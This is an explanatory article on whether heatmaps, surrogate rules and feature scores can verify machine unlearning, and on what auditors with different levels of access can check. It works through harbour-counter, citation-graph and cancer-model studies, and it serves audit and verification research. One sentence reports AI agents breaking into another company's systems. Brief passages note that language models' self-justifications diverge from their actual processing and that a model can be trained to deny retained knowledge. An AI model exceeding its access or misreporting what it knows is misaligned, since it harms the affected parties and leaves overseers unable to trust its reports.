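# Verifying and trusting explanations after machine unlearning and other model changes

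## What is an explanation after unlearning supposed to show, and to whom?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to around 2016, when engineers and policymakers began to ask how the European right to have personal data erased might apply to models as well as databases. A model trained on someone's photographs can still be influenced by them long after the files are deleted. The company that alters the model has to convince somebody that the change worked. As evidence, it may offer explanations, which are pictures, rules or sentences that describe how the model now arrives at its outputs. How strong that evidence is depends on the claim it has to support and on what its reader can check.

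A camera system on a harbour front takes thermal images of the quay and gives a single total for the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in each one. A regulator orders the operator to stop using images of people. The operator alters the model and publishes heatmaps, which use colour to mark the regions of an image that contributed most to the count. The colour covers pedestrians and vans in the old heatmaps but only vans in the new ones. The order and the published heatmaps are hypothetical, but Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, trained a very similar system on footage from a dataset of just over a million thermal frames.

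### What the operator has to undo

The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is the one in service before the change, and the unlearned model is the result of the change. Both are contrasted with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) define exact unlearning in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set. Training involves chance, so A(D) is a distribution of possible models, and the original model w is one draw from it. An unlearning method M produces a new model w′ = M(w, D_f). The unlearning is exact if w′ follows the distribution A(D_r), so that no statistical test could distinguish it from a model trained without the forget set.

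Exact methods work by retraining. The simplest discards the original model and trains a new one from scratch, which is often too expensive for the largest models. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a less expensive method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote. After a deletion request, only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted data need retraining. This would suit a dock worker who wants the few clips of herself removed. It would help far less with an order to remove people in general, because people presumably appear in nearly every shard.

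Approximate methods keep the original weights and adjust them. Pujol Vidal and colleagues tried four, each ending with three passes over corrected data, compared with ten passes for training from scratch. One method used only those three passes. Two others first removed or reset the 95 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitude, and the fourth first added random noise to the weights of the image-processing layers. Researchers have proved that some approximate methods, under stated assumptions, produce a model close to a retrained one, but Pujol Vidal and colleagues offer no such proof for these four.

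The researchers made the "corrected data" by subtracting people from the labels rather than deleting the frames that contained them. A frame with three pedestrians and two vans would go from a label of 5 to a label of 2. Their retrained reference model therefore still learned from images of pedestrians, although it never learned to count them. An operator ordered to stop using images of people would have to delete the frames themselves, and then decide what to do about cyclists, whose bicycles it still needs to count. Bogen and colleagues explain why no formula can settle this. Retraining can leave out particular items of data, but a concept such as "Spiderman" (their example) or "person" appears in countless items, and somebody has to decide which ones it covers.

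### Three claims

"The system no longer uses images of people" could mean several things. An audit, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes it, weighs evidence against a specified claim, a scope and criteria for judging whether the claim holds. The operator's sentence could stand for any of three claims:

- The decision claim: this is why the model gave this count for this frame.
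- The change claim: this is what the modification altered. Pedestrians used to raise the count and now they do not.
- The removal claim: the target is gone, and nobody can recover information about it from the model.

An accurate heatmap of a single frame supports the decision claim. A pair of heatmaps, one from the original model and one from the unlearned model, gives some support to the change claim, but a difference between them does not show what caused it, since random noise in the weights would also change the heatmap. The removal claim is much broader because it covers everything the model retains, including information that no current output depends on.

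A toy version of the counter makes the gap visible. Suppose that deep in the network one unit, v, responds to vehicles and another, h, responds to people, and that the last layer computes

count = a·v + b·h.

Training on the corrected labels pushes b to zero. Changing a pedestrian's pixels then no longer affects the count, so any method that scores pixels by their effect on the count correctly gives the pedestrian a score of zero. But h still responds whenever someone walks past, and anyone who has the weights can read h directly or restore b to recover the people counter. The heatmap is therefore not evidence that the people counter has been removed.

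Real networks do not divide their work so neatly, but Pujol Vidal and colleagues accept the same point about their own system. They write that relabelling changes the task but the model may keep internal representations of human features, so they also tried pruning and noise. Under all four methods, the heatmap weight on people fell, though not as far as in the retrained reference.

Conversely, colour over a pedestrian in the new heatmaps would not prove that the operator had kept the forbidden frames. Bogen and colleagues note that if a developer deletes every training example containing a telephone number and retrains, the model may still produce that number from what it learned about other numbers. A counter trained without pedestrians might likewise mistake a pedestrian's warm, upright shape for a motorcycle. Removing data from training does not necessarily remove an ability from the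 model, so the operator needs to state which of the two it claims to have done.

### Five kinds of explanation

The operator's heatmaps are attributions, explanations that score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Pujol Vidal and colleagues computed theirs with SIDU (similarity difference and uniqueness). This method makes masks from the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which record where each learned pattern appears in the image. It weights each mask by how much applying it to the image changes the output and by how distinct that change is from those the other masks produce, then adds the weighted masks together to form the heatmap.

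Surrogate rules replace the model with a simpler one that a person can read. In *Forget and Explain*, Ahsan, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as academic papers connected by citations. They fitted a three-level decision tree to the model's predictions and read each path through the tree as an if-then rule. After unlearning, they fitted a new tree and counted the rules that had disappeared. They present their explanations, including heatmaps, as evidence for "regulators, developers, and affected users", but treat the rule count only as a diagnostic because such trees can vary for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

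Recourse tells a person what to change to get a better decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that the same application with £3,000 less debt would have passed. Recourse is useful for scoring and hiring systems, but not for the harbour counter, which makes no decisions about individuals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that many techniques for deriving recourse from a model's outputs alone do not reliably identify which inputs cause the decision.

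A self-report is a language model's own statement about what it knows, what it has forgotten or how it was changed. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether it retains anything about a named person, and the chatbot might reply that it does not. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that when language models justify their decisions, the justifications tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. An operator can also train a model to deny knowledge, since a denial is an output like any other.

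Analysts can examine a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. For the harbour counter, an analyst could record these numbers for thousands of frames and train a probe, a small separate model, to guess from them whether a person is in view. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the network contains information about people, whatever the heatmaps look like, and this bears on the removal claim. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since a better one might succeed. Casper and colleagues argue, though, that failure to read a distinction out of a model's internals is still stronger evidence than a collection of good outputs.

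### Accurate, convincing, checkable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two qualities that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Its explanations can be plausible with no assurance that they are faithful, because it learns to produce the reasons a person would give, and nothing ties those reasons to the model whose decision it is meant to explain. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the harbour model counts vans partly by the heat their engines leave on the wet quay, a faithful heatmap will highlight a patch of empty ground, and most readers will take it for a fault.

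Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight participants rate explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications. Their faithfulness ratings showed almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (below 0.03), and their trust in wrong classifications was 96 to 98 per cent of their trust in right ones. The sample is very small, and the faithfulness measure is doubtful because it relied on words that human annotators had marked as decisive, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is closer to measuring plausibility. The finding that participants trusted wrong classifications almost as much as right ones does not depend on that measure,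 and it is the more worrying result for an operator's published heatmaps.

Two further properties of an explanation depend on its reader. An explanation is verifiable if someone other than its author can check its claims with the access they have. It is trustworthy if it supports correct expectations about the model's behaviour. Suppose the harbour operator releases its model and code along with the heatmaps. The heatmaps are then verifiable, because anyone can regenerate them. But a reader who concludes from them that the system cannot pick out people will be wrong if something like h is still at work, and for that reader the heatmaps are not trustworthy. Suppose instead that the operator retrained the model without any frames showing people and posted a sign on the quay saying so. A passer-by who believes the sign has a correct expectation but cannot check it.

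### Who can check what

Casper and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. White-box access lets them inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It matters a great deal for unlearning because the weights contain no list of the frames used in training, so a claim about which frames were used has to be checked against records.

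Job titles are a poor guide to who has which kind of access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to internal teams, grey-box to trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box to regulators, and black-box to outside researchers and users. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the external regulator as its standard example of an investigator with black-box access, and defines access by what a person can obtain in a given case. By that definition, even the harbour operator may have limited access. If it bought the counting model from a supplier, it has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data, so it cannot fully check the assurances it publishes.

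| Reader | Usually has | Can check | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the counting model | Weights, activations, training records, original model | All three claims, as far as its tests reach | Little except the tests themselves |
| Operator with a bought-in model | Outputs, logs, settings | Whether people still raise the count | What the weights retain; what the supplier trained on |
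| Outside auditor | Anything from queries alone to supervised access to internals | Counts on images of its own choosing; heatmaps and probes if it can see activations | Whatever the provider withholds |
| Person on the quay | A written notice and the published heatmaps | Whether the two agree with each other | All three claims |

Vadlamani and colleagues assign users black-box access. The person on the quay has less than that, because she cannot send the camera an image and read off the count.

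Whether an auditor can reproduce the operator's heatmaps also depends on access. SIDU needs activations from the last convolutional layer, so an auditor limited to queries cannot run it. Such an auditor can use methods that alter parts of the image and measure how the count changes, but these methods work differently from SIDU, and some use random sampling, so their results vary from run to run. A mismatch with the published heatmaps would therefore be hard to interpret.

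More seriously, the operator chose what to publish. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what an auditor needs to notice doctored evidence. They trained auditing networks to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task, and the early hidden layers helped most. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for a different task, estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups. The experiments used small classifiers, so the results may differ for large models.

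Outside auditors can often only query the most advanced AI systems, and their access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

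## Can comparing explanations before and after deletion show that a model has forgotten?

A developer who still has the original model can generate explanations for both versions and compare them. The comparison can show that the model now uses its inputs differently, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has forgotten the deleted data. In one published design for this comparison, a developer could pass most of the measures without changing the model.

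### How the comparison works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and an explainer (the procedure that produces explanations), run it on the original model and store the results.
2. Unlearn the forget set.
3. Run the same explainer, with the same settings, on the unlearned model.
4. Measure the difference. If a retrained reference is available, measure that too, to see how large the difference ought to be.

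The explanations usually consist of scores for parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the nodes of a graph or the words of a prompt. Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, based on what a model does, and parametric ones, based on its internal parameters. Comparing explanations falls somewhere between the two, since an explainer such as SIDU, which produced the harbour heatmaps, uses both the model's behaviour and its parameters.

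At first, researchers compared explanations by eye. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) presented attention maps, which highlight the image areas that matter most for a prediction, for pictures from the face dataset VGGFace2. The maps highlighted the face for the original model but not for the retrained model. One variant of the unlearning method, Boundary Shrink, moved the model's attention entirely to the background, while another, Boundary Expanding, moved only part of it.

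*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps from an original model, an unlearned model and a reference model, which it calls the oracle, on three example images. Grad-CAM is an explainer that weights a layer's feature maps by the gradients of the output. On a ship from the forget set, the original model's heatmap covered the hull and much of its surroundings. The unlearned model's heatmap was sparser, and the model's confidence fell below even the oracle's. The heatmap also changed on a car from the test set, which was not part of the data to be forgotten. It followed the car's outline more closely after unlearning.

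Forgetting therefore doesn't change heatmaps in one consistent way. It moved attention to the background for the faces and shrank it for the ship, and unlearning also changed the heatmap of a car that was never a target. A reader who saw only the before and after heatmaps couldn't tell which changes were right. The oracle's heatmap helps, but three images are too few to show how the model behaves in general.

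### The harbour heatmaps, measured

Pujol Vidal and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with two defined measures, which they applied to every version of the harbour counter. They believed theirs was the first work to use explainable AI to verify unlearning, but the work with face pictures had done so the year before.

Heatmap Coverage is the share of a heatmap's total weight that falls on the objects of interest, averaged over N images:

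HC = (1/N) Σ [ sum(H ⊙ M) / sum(H) ]

H is the heatmap. M is a mask that is 1 inside the annotators' boxes around those objects and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. If a heatmap's values add up to 1,000 and those inside the boxes add up to 4, coverage is 0.004. Pujol Vidal and colleagues calculated coverage once for people and once for the objects the model still had to count. After successful unlearning, coverage of people should fall.

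Attention Shift compares an unlearned model's heatmap H_u with the original model's heatmap H_o for the same image:

AS = (1/N) Σ std(H_u − H_o)

Here std is the standard deviation over all pixels. The value is zero if the two heatmaps are identical and grows as they diverge.

The table below uses the researchers' names for the four unlearning methods. Finetune trains the model on corrected labels alone. Before that training, Prune removes small weights, Reinit resets them and Confuse adds noise. The last column is an added calculation, explained below the table.

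| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Coverage of retained objects (×10⁻³) | Coverage of people (×10⁻³) | Attention Shift (×10⁻⁵) | Share of gap in human coverage closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0430 | 3.3170 | 3.903 | 3.977 | – | 0% |
| Retrained | 0.5531 | 0.8877 | 3.299 | 1.223 | 2.085 | 100% |
| Finetune | 0.6112 | 0.9522 | 6.827 | 2.802 | 1.426 | 43% |
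| Prune | 0.6128 | 0.9526 | 6.434 | 2.511 | 1.391 | 53% |
| Reinit | 0.5693 | 0.9090 | 5.464 | 2.214 | 1.486 | 64% |
| Confuse | 0.5866 | 0.9327 | 7.632 | 1.989 | 1.492 | 72% |

All four unlearned models have counting errors close to the retrained model's, averaging 0.57 to 0.61 objects per frame compared with 0.55, so an operator judging by these errors alone might call any of them a success. The original model's error is high, presumably because it still counts people and the corrected labels exclude them.

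The heatmaps separate them much more clearly than the counting errors do. Coverage of people is 3.977 in the original model and 1.223 in the retrained one, a gap of 2.754. Fine-tuning lowers coverage to 2.802, closing about 43 per cent of the gap, and Confuse closes about 72 per cent. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that some attention to people remains in all four. This is the comparison's most useful finding, because the counting errors gave no sign of it. However, the table gives only one value per model, with no spread over repeated runs. Two models that differ only in their random seed also produce different heatmaps, so the eight-point difference between Reinit and Confuse may be random variation.

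Coverage of the retained objects (bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles) is higher in every unlearned model than in the retrained one, and in the Confuse model it is 2.3 times as high. Pujol Vidal and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the model concentrates on the objects it is supposed to count. They suggest that it comes from the correlation between classes, such as a bicycle and its rider. An operator who wants a good counter would welcome more weight on the vans.

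Unlearning, however, aims to match a model that never learned to count people, and by that standard the extra coverage is a mismatch. The original model is 0.604 away from this retrained model on this measure, while the nearest unlearned model, Reinit, is 2.165 away. Unlearning therefore moved all four models further from the reference on retained objects. Confuse, whose heatmap would look cleanest to a regulator because it has the least colour on pedestrians and the most on vans, is the furthest away at 4.333.

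Some of this difference may come from extra training, since the unlearned models had three more passes in total than the retrained one. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Confuse model retains more about people. Training for three more passes with the old labels would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

Attention Shift is harder to interpret because it has no direction. Moving a given amount of weight from a pedestrian to a van produces the same value as moving it back. The retrained model's shift was 2.085, while the unlearned models' shifts were at most 1.492. Pujol Vidal and colleagues take this as a sign that the unlearned models still attend to people. But the retrained model started from random weights and the unlearned models started from the original model's weights, which alone would make the retrained model's heatmaps differ more from the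 original's.

The coverage values are also very small. In the original model, people and retained objects together receive less than 1 per cent of the heatmap's weight, and the rest falls on water, quay and everything else outside the boxes. Low values are expected because the objects are small in these images, which come from a high, low-resolution camera. A uniform heatmap would score the boxes' share of the image area. Without that share for comparison, a coverage of 0.004 could mean that the model concentrates on people or that it ignores them. Zero is also the wrong target for people, because a rider's box overlaps the bicycle's box, and a model that correctly attends to the bicycle puts some weight inside both.

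The example pictures do not settle the question either. Pujol Vidal and colleagues describe the heatmaps of both the original and retrained models as showing significant attention to people, yet the retrained model's average coverage of people is 69 per cent lower than the original's. A few selected frames can give a different impression from the average.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues also acknowledge that their whole analysis assumes SIDU identifies the important regions correctly, and that researchers have no agreed way to check this.

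Despite these weaknesses, the design ensures that any change in the numbers comes from a change in the weights, because the test frames are the same before and after deletion and SIDU involves no random sampling. If the operator ran the comparison on the original model twice, Attention Shift would be exactly zero and coverage of people would stay at 3.977.

### Deleting nodes from a citation network

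Ahsan and colleagues applied the same idea to graph neural networks, where the test inputs change. In Cora, one of their five datasets, each node is an academic paper, each link is a citation, and the model predicts a paper's subject. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. With two layers, a paper's prediction depends on papers up to two links away, so a deleted paper may have influenced the predictions for the papers around it.

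The researchers used two types of graph neural network. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines information from a node's neighbours by a fixed rule, and a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They chose 5 per cent of the nodes at random as the forget set and compared four ways of unlearning them: retraining from scratch and three published methods (GNNDelete, GraphEditor and IDEA). The other datasets were Citeseer, Pubmed and two co-author networks, one in computer science and one in physics. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

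Their explainer gives each node v an attribution a_v, the size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the node's features. A large a_v means a small change to those features would change the loss a lot. They stored these scores for the original model and computed them again after deletion. In the formulas, F is the set of forgotten nodes, V is the set of all n original nodes, V′ is the set of nodes that remain, and E and E′ are the sets of links before and after deletion.

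- Residual Attribution is the forgotten nodes' share of all attribution after unlearning: RA = 100% × Σ_F a_v(after) / Σ_V′ a_u(after).
- Heatmap Shift is the average change in a node's score: HS = (1/n) Σ_V |a_v(before) − a_v(after)|.
- Explainability Score Deviation is the same average over the forgotten nodes only: ESD = (1/|F|) Σ_F |a_v(before) − a_v(after)|.
- Graph Edit Distance counts the links that appear in only one of two local graphs: GED = |E \ E′| + |E′ \ E|. The local graph consists of everything within two links of a forgotten node.
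- Graph Rule Shift is the number of rules lost from the surrogate decision tree: GRS = |R(before)| − |R(after)|.

They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether a record was in its training data. Their attack classifies a record as training data when the model's loss on it is low. They scored the attack by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

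These are the average results for the GCN on Cora:

| Method | RA before | RA after | HS | ESD | GED | GRS | Attack AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 4.77% | 0.00% | 0.016 | 0.014 | 6,975 | 4.67 | 0.520 → 0.525 |
| GNNDelete | 4.74% | 0.00% | 0.015 | 0.014 | 6,975 | 2.00 | 0.520 → 0.515 |
| GraphEditor | 4.70% | 5.32% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 1,113 | 7.33 | 0.520 → 0.521 |
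| IDEA | 5.00% | 4.77% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.519 → 0.519 |

Ahsan and colleagues call unlearning effective if the forgotten nodes carry almost no attribution and the surrounding routes of influence have changed, as shown by a large edit distance and "substantive" shifts in HS and ESD. They set no threshold for "substantive". By these conditions, they judge that retraining and GNNDelete achieve near-complete forgetting, GraphEditor achieves partial forgetting, and IDEA leaves the model essentially unchanged. The other datasets give the same ranking. GraphEditor's residual attribution rose on Cora, which they explain as an effect of the ratio, since cutting links around the forgotten nodes can lower every node's score and still leave the forgotten nodes with a larger share.

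### The same test on an unchanged model

Zitnik Lab's *General Strategy for Unlearning in Graph Neural Networks*, which introduces GNNDelete, warns that removing data from a graph is not enough, because a model trained on the old graph may still contain information about what was removed. A verification test therefore has to distinguish a change in the graph from a change in the model. The developer can check this with an unchanged-weights control, which involves deleting the nodes from the graph, keeping the original model's weights, and running the whole comparison. A sound test should show no unlearning, because the model has not changed.

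Ahsan and colleagues do not report such a control. Their formulas nevertheless determine most of what it would give, and a tiny example shows why. Suppose paper A cites papers B and C, and the model scores A's subject as

score = w·(x_A + x_B + x_C),

where each x is a paper's single feature and w is a weight learned in training. Changing any of the three features changes the score at the same rate, so each paper receives a third of the attribution. Now remove B from the graph and leave w alone. The score becomes w·(x_A + x_C). B's share of the attribution is zero and a link has gone, but w still contains whatever it absorbed from B during training.

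The same reasoning applies to Cora. Here are the values that follow from the published definitions if someone runs the original GCN on the reduced graph, taking a deleted node's later attribution as zero:

| Measure | Original weights, reduced graph | Reported for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Residual Attribution | 0% | 0% |
| Explainability Score Deviation | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Graph Edit Distance | 6,975 | 6,975 |
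| Heatmap Shift | At least 0.0007; the rest needs a run | 0.016 |
| Graph Rule Shift | Needs a run | 4.67 |
| Attack AUC after deletion | Needs a run | 0.525 |

Residual Attribution is zero whenever the target nodes have been removed from the graph, because removed nodes have no scores to add up. Ahsan and colleagues note this and describe it as the expected result for methods that delete the targets. They therefore rely on the other measures to show that the neighbourhood's influence changed as well.

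But two of those measures do not depend on the model's new weights. Because the deleted nodes' later scores are zero, ESD is the average score those nodes had in the original model, so retraining and GNNDelete both get 0.014. The edit distance compares two sets of links, and it depends on which nodes were deleted and how the researchers drew the neighbourhoods around them. Retraining and GNNDelete therefore both get 6,975 on Cora, and their averages are identical on every other dataset with the GCN.

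Ahsan and colleagues used the same forget sets for both types of network, so the edit distance should not depend on the type either. But on Cora it is 6,975 for the GCN and 7,151 for the GAT, and they give no reason for the difference. They link to their code, and running it on the original weights would test both this discrepancy and the predictions above.

Heatmap Shift is more informative. It averages over all the nodes, and the deleted 5 per cent contribute only about 0.0007 (5 per cent of 0.014) of the 0.016 reported for retraining. The rest comes from papers still in the graph, whose scores depend on both the new weights and the new graph. A paper that loses a neighbour gets a different score even from an unchanged model. Only the control can show how the 0.016 divides between the two causes. We could learn almost nothing about unlearning from the measure if the original weights gave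 0.015 on the reduced graph, but a good deal if they gave 0.002.

For now, the original model would meet the attribution condition and most of the neighbourhood condition, even though it has forgotten nothing. Whether it would pass completely depends on how large a Heatmap Shift must be to count as substantive.

The same flaw affects the ranking of the methods. IDEA has an edit distance of zero, so its "after" measurements used a local graph with all its links in place. Its residual attribution of 4.77 per cent and the retrained model's 0 per cent therefore come from different graphs. Given the full graph, a retrained model would presumably also assign some attribution to the forgotten papers, because it still combines every paper with its neighbours. IDEA is presented as a certified method, one with a mathematical guarantee about what remains. It may still have failed here, but comparing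 results from different graphs cannot show whether it did.

These measures also had little to detect at the start. Before unlearning, the forgotten nodes made up 5 per cent of all nodes and carried between 4.2 and 5.6 per cent of the attribution across all datasets and methods, so as a group they mattered about as much as any other nodes would have. The drop from 4.77 per cent to zero is therefore about what removing any 5 per cent of the nodes would produce. An audit would be more demanding if it targeted nodes on which the original model relied unusually heavily, because unlearning would then have a particular dependence to remove.

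The four "before" values on Cora also vary, from 4.70 to 5.00 per cent. They ought to agree, because for each seed every method has the same forget set and no model has yet been altered. IDEA's reported change after unlearning, 0.23 points, is smaller than this 0.30-point range.

Membership inference could show even less change after deletion. On the original model, the attack's AUC was 0.520, with a standard deviation of 0.017 over three seeds, which is barely better than guessing. On a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten papers, it was 0.525. Ahsan and colleagues point out that the attack averages over the whole graph and that its score may shift in either direction, and they use it only as a supplementary check. But they also claim that their explanations reveal residual memorisation that membership inference misses. The attack was too weak from the start to support that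 claim, because its score would be near chance whether or not the model remembered anything.

On Citeseer the attack worked a little better, with an AUC of 0.559 before unlearning. GNNDelete lowered it to 0.526, and retraining lowered it only to 0.553. The retrained model never saw the deleted data, so GNNDelete's lower AUC more likely reflects some additional change to the model than more thorough forgetting. The sensible target is therefore the retrained model's AUC rather than the lowest possible one.

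Graph Rule Shift does depend on the new model's predictions, but it is erratic. GraphEditor, which Ahsan and colleagues judge to have forgotten only partly, lost the most rules on Cora, 7.33 on average. The printed formula takes the difference between the two trees' rule counts, which cannot exceed seven because a three-level tree has between one and eight rules. They presumably counted the old rules that no longer appeared in the new tree instead. By that count, a rule can disappear because a threshold moved slightly, so they are right to treat the measure only as a diagnostic.

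Their other caveats are also sensible. They compare attribution shifts only within a dataset, because gradient scales differ between datasets, and they treat the edit distance as a relative indicator. They use one basic explainer, make no claims about other explainers or tasks, and say their results are meant for research evaluation, not legal compliance. None of these caveats addresses the changed graph, which is the more serious problem.

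The developer could fix much of this by deleting the nodes first and then explaining the original, unlearned and retrained models on the same reduced graph. The original model would then have a Heatmap Shift of zero, any shift in the unlearned model would come from its weights, and the retrained model's shift would indicate how much to expect. The edit distance would be zero for all three, so it could be left out. To test the models on the forgotten papers themselves, the developer could add those papers back as test inputs for all three and check whether the unlearned model scores them as the retrained one does.

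The edit distance would still be useful as a record of what happened to the data. Someone who asks a social network to erase her account wants it gone from the graph as well as from the model, and a count of removed links is reasonable evidence about the graph.

### Feature scores in a cancer model

Kasrelou's master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Verifiability of Unlearning Schemes Through Local Explanation* (2025), tried the comparison with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions. The linear model's coefficients show how much each feature mattered near that input. Kasrelou's model used 15 clinical and personal features to predict whether a breast-cancer patient had survived, and the forget set was the first 1,200 of roughly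 3,200 training records. Kasrelou tried six unlearning methods and took a redistribution of importance among the features as evidence of unlearning.

Data pruning, one of the six, removed the 1,200 records from the training data, so the test most needs to work here. Yet the LIME scores after pruning match the original model's to four decimal places on all 15 features. N stage, which describes the tumour's spread to lymph nodes, scores 0.0422 in both models, and months of survival scores −0.1353. The thesis's text nevertheless describes a significant increase in the importance of N stage after data pruning.

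The two models were almost certainly different, since their accuracies are 89 and 87 per cent. LIME's random sampling makes such exact agreement between explanations very unlikely, even for similar models. Kasrelou most probably explained the original model twice or copied the column by mistake. If the figures are right, though, the criterion failed to detect a genuine removal.

Model shifting, which added 0.01 to weights and biases in the network, did redistribute feature importance. The importance of one cancer-staging feature went from −0.0533 to 0.0071, a large change compared with others in the table. By the thesis's criterion, this would count as local evidence of forgetting, although the procedure did not single out the data to be forgotten. Kasrelou describes it as targeting the first 1,200 samples, but a network's weights do not belong to individual training records.

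Comparison with a model retrained without the deleted records would have helped to resolve this. Kasrelou's method chapter names such a model as a standard for validation, but the table of feature scores has no column for one. The thesis's other check, membership inference, does not resolve it either. The thesis reports average "confidence" of about 0.15 to 0.20 for five of the six methods, but with two possible outcomes, a model's confidence in its own prediction cannot be below 0.5. The figures are presumably the average predicted probability of one particular outcome. If so, similar averages for training and test patients would mainly show that the two groups had similar prognoses.

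## Which baselines and consistency checks give a change in an explanation meaning?

In Kasrelou's cancer model, the importance of one staging feature changed sign after model shifting. Training the same network twice might have changed it just as much, and nobody can tell whether a change in an explanation is large without measuring this baseline. The baseline helps little, however, if the explainer hardly responds to the model, so a developer also has to test the explainer on a single model.

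### Four comparisons

E(f) is the explanation of model f on a fixed set of inputs, and d is a distance between two explanations, which is zero when they are identical. The original model is o, the unlearned model is u, and r and r′ are two retrained references that differ only in their random seed. The last column gives invented values for hypothetical heatmaps from the harbour counter.

| Comparison | Distance | What it tells | Invented value |
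|---|---|---|---|
| Original with unlearned | d(E(o), E(u)) | Whether anything changed | 0.30 |
| Unlearned with retrained | d(E(u), E(r)) | How far the result is from where it should be | 0.25 |
| Retrained with retrained | d(E(r), E(r′)) | Seed variation, the difference that chance in training produces | 0.12 |
| Forget inputs with matched retained inputs | d(E(o), E(u)), once for each group | Whether the change is specific to the target | 0.30 and 0.06 |

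The explanation moved by 0.30, two and a half times as far as a new seed would move it. But its distance from the reference is still about twice the seed variation, so the heatmaps still differ from those of a model that never learned to count people. An operator who published only the 0.30 would make the unlearning look thorough.

Even these numbers don't show whether unlearning moved the heatmaps toward the reference or away from it, because that depends on how far the original was from the reference. If d is a true metric, 0.30 and 0.25 are compatible with any starting distance between 0.05 and 0.55. Unlearning brought the heatmaps a good part of the way to the reference if they started at 0.45, but took them further away if they started at 0.15, as happened to the real harbour models' coverage of retained objects. A developer with a retrained model can measure the starting distance with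 almost no extra work.

The last row checks for general drift. Matched inputs resemble the forget inputs but come from the retain set, for example other images of the same class. If explanations change by 0.30 on the forget inputs and 0.06 on the matched ones, the change is specific to the target. It would be general drift if the explanations for the matched inputs had changed by 0.28.

Unlearning can change a model in the wrong direction. In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) reconstruct training samples from a model's weights before and after unlearning. Their formal condition for verification is only that the two sets of reconstructions differ. Yet they found that some methods based on fine-tuning changed the model but seemed to increase the influence of the samples they were meant to remove.

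One pair of retrained models gives an unreliable estimate of seed variation, since two models can be close by chance. With nineteen retrained models, a developer could run a proper test. Under exact unlearning, the unlearned model is another draw from the same distribution, so the probability that it has the largest average distance from the rest is 1 in 20. The original model should go through the same test, for the same reason as the unchanged-weights control. If it also looks like an ordinary member of the group, the explanations cannot be used to distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one that was not.

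### How large seed variation is

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model on each of several text-classification datasets. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the training texts, the units that dropout switched off, and the initial weights of the classification layer. They kept models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and texts to which every model gave the same label. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the network to the individual words and involves no randomness, so any disagreement between explanations came from training. They measured stability as the average correlation between each model's explanation and the mean of the other models' explanations.

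In the simplest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The explanations were almost the same in all 100 models compared. Shuffling the words of the sentences made the explanations slightly less stable, although every model still classified perfectly. Stability differed more between real tasks. Explanations were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion. The texts also differed in length and language, so the cause is uncertain, but a developer cannot assume that seed variation measured on one task applies to another. All 200 models also shared their pretrained weights. Retraining from scratch would vary those too and probably produce more variation in the explanations.

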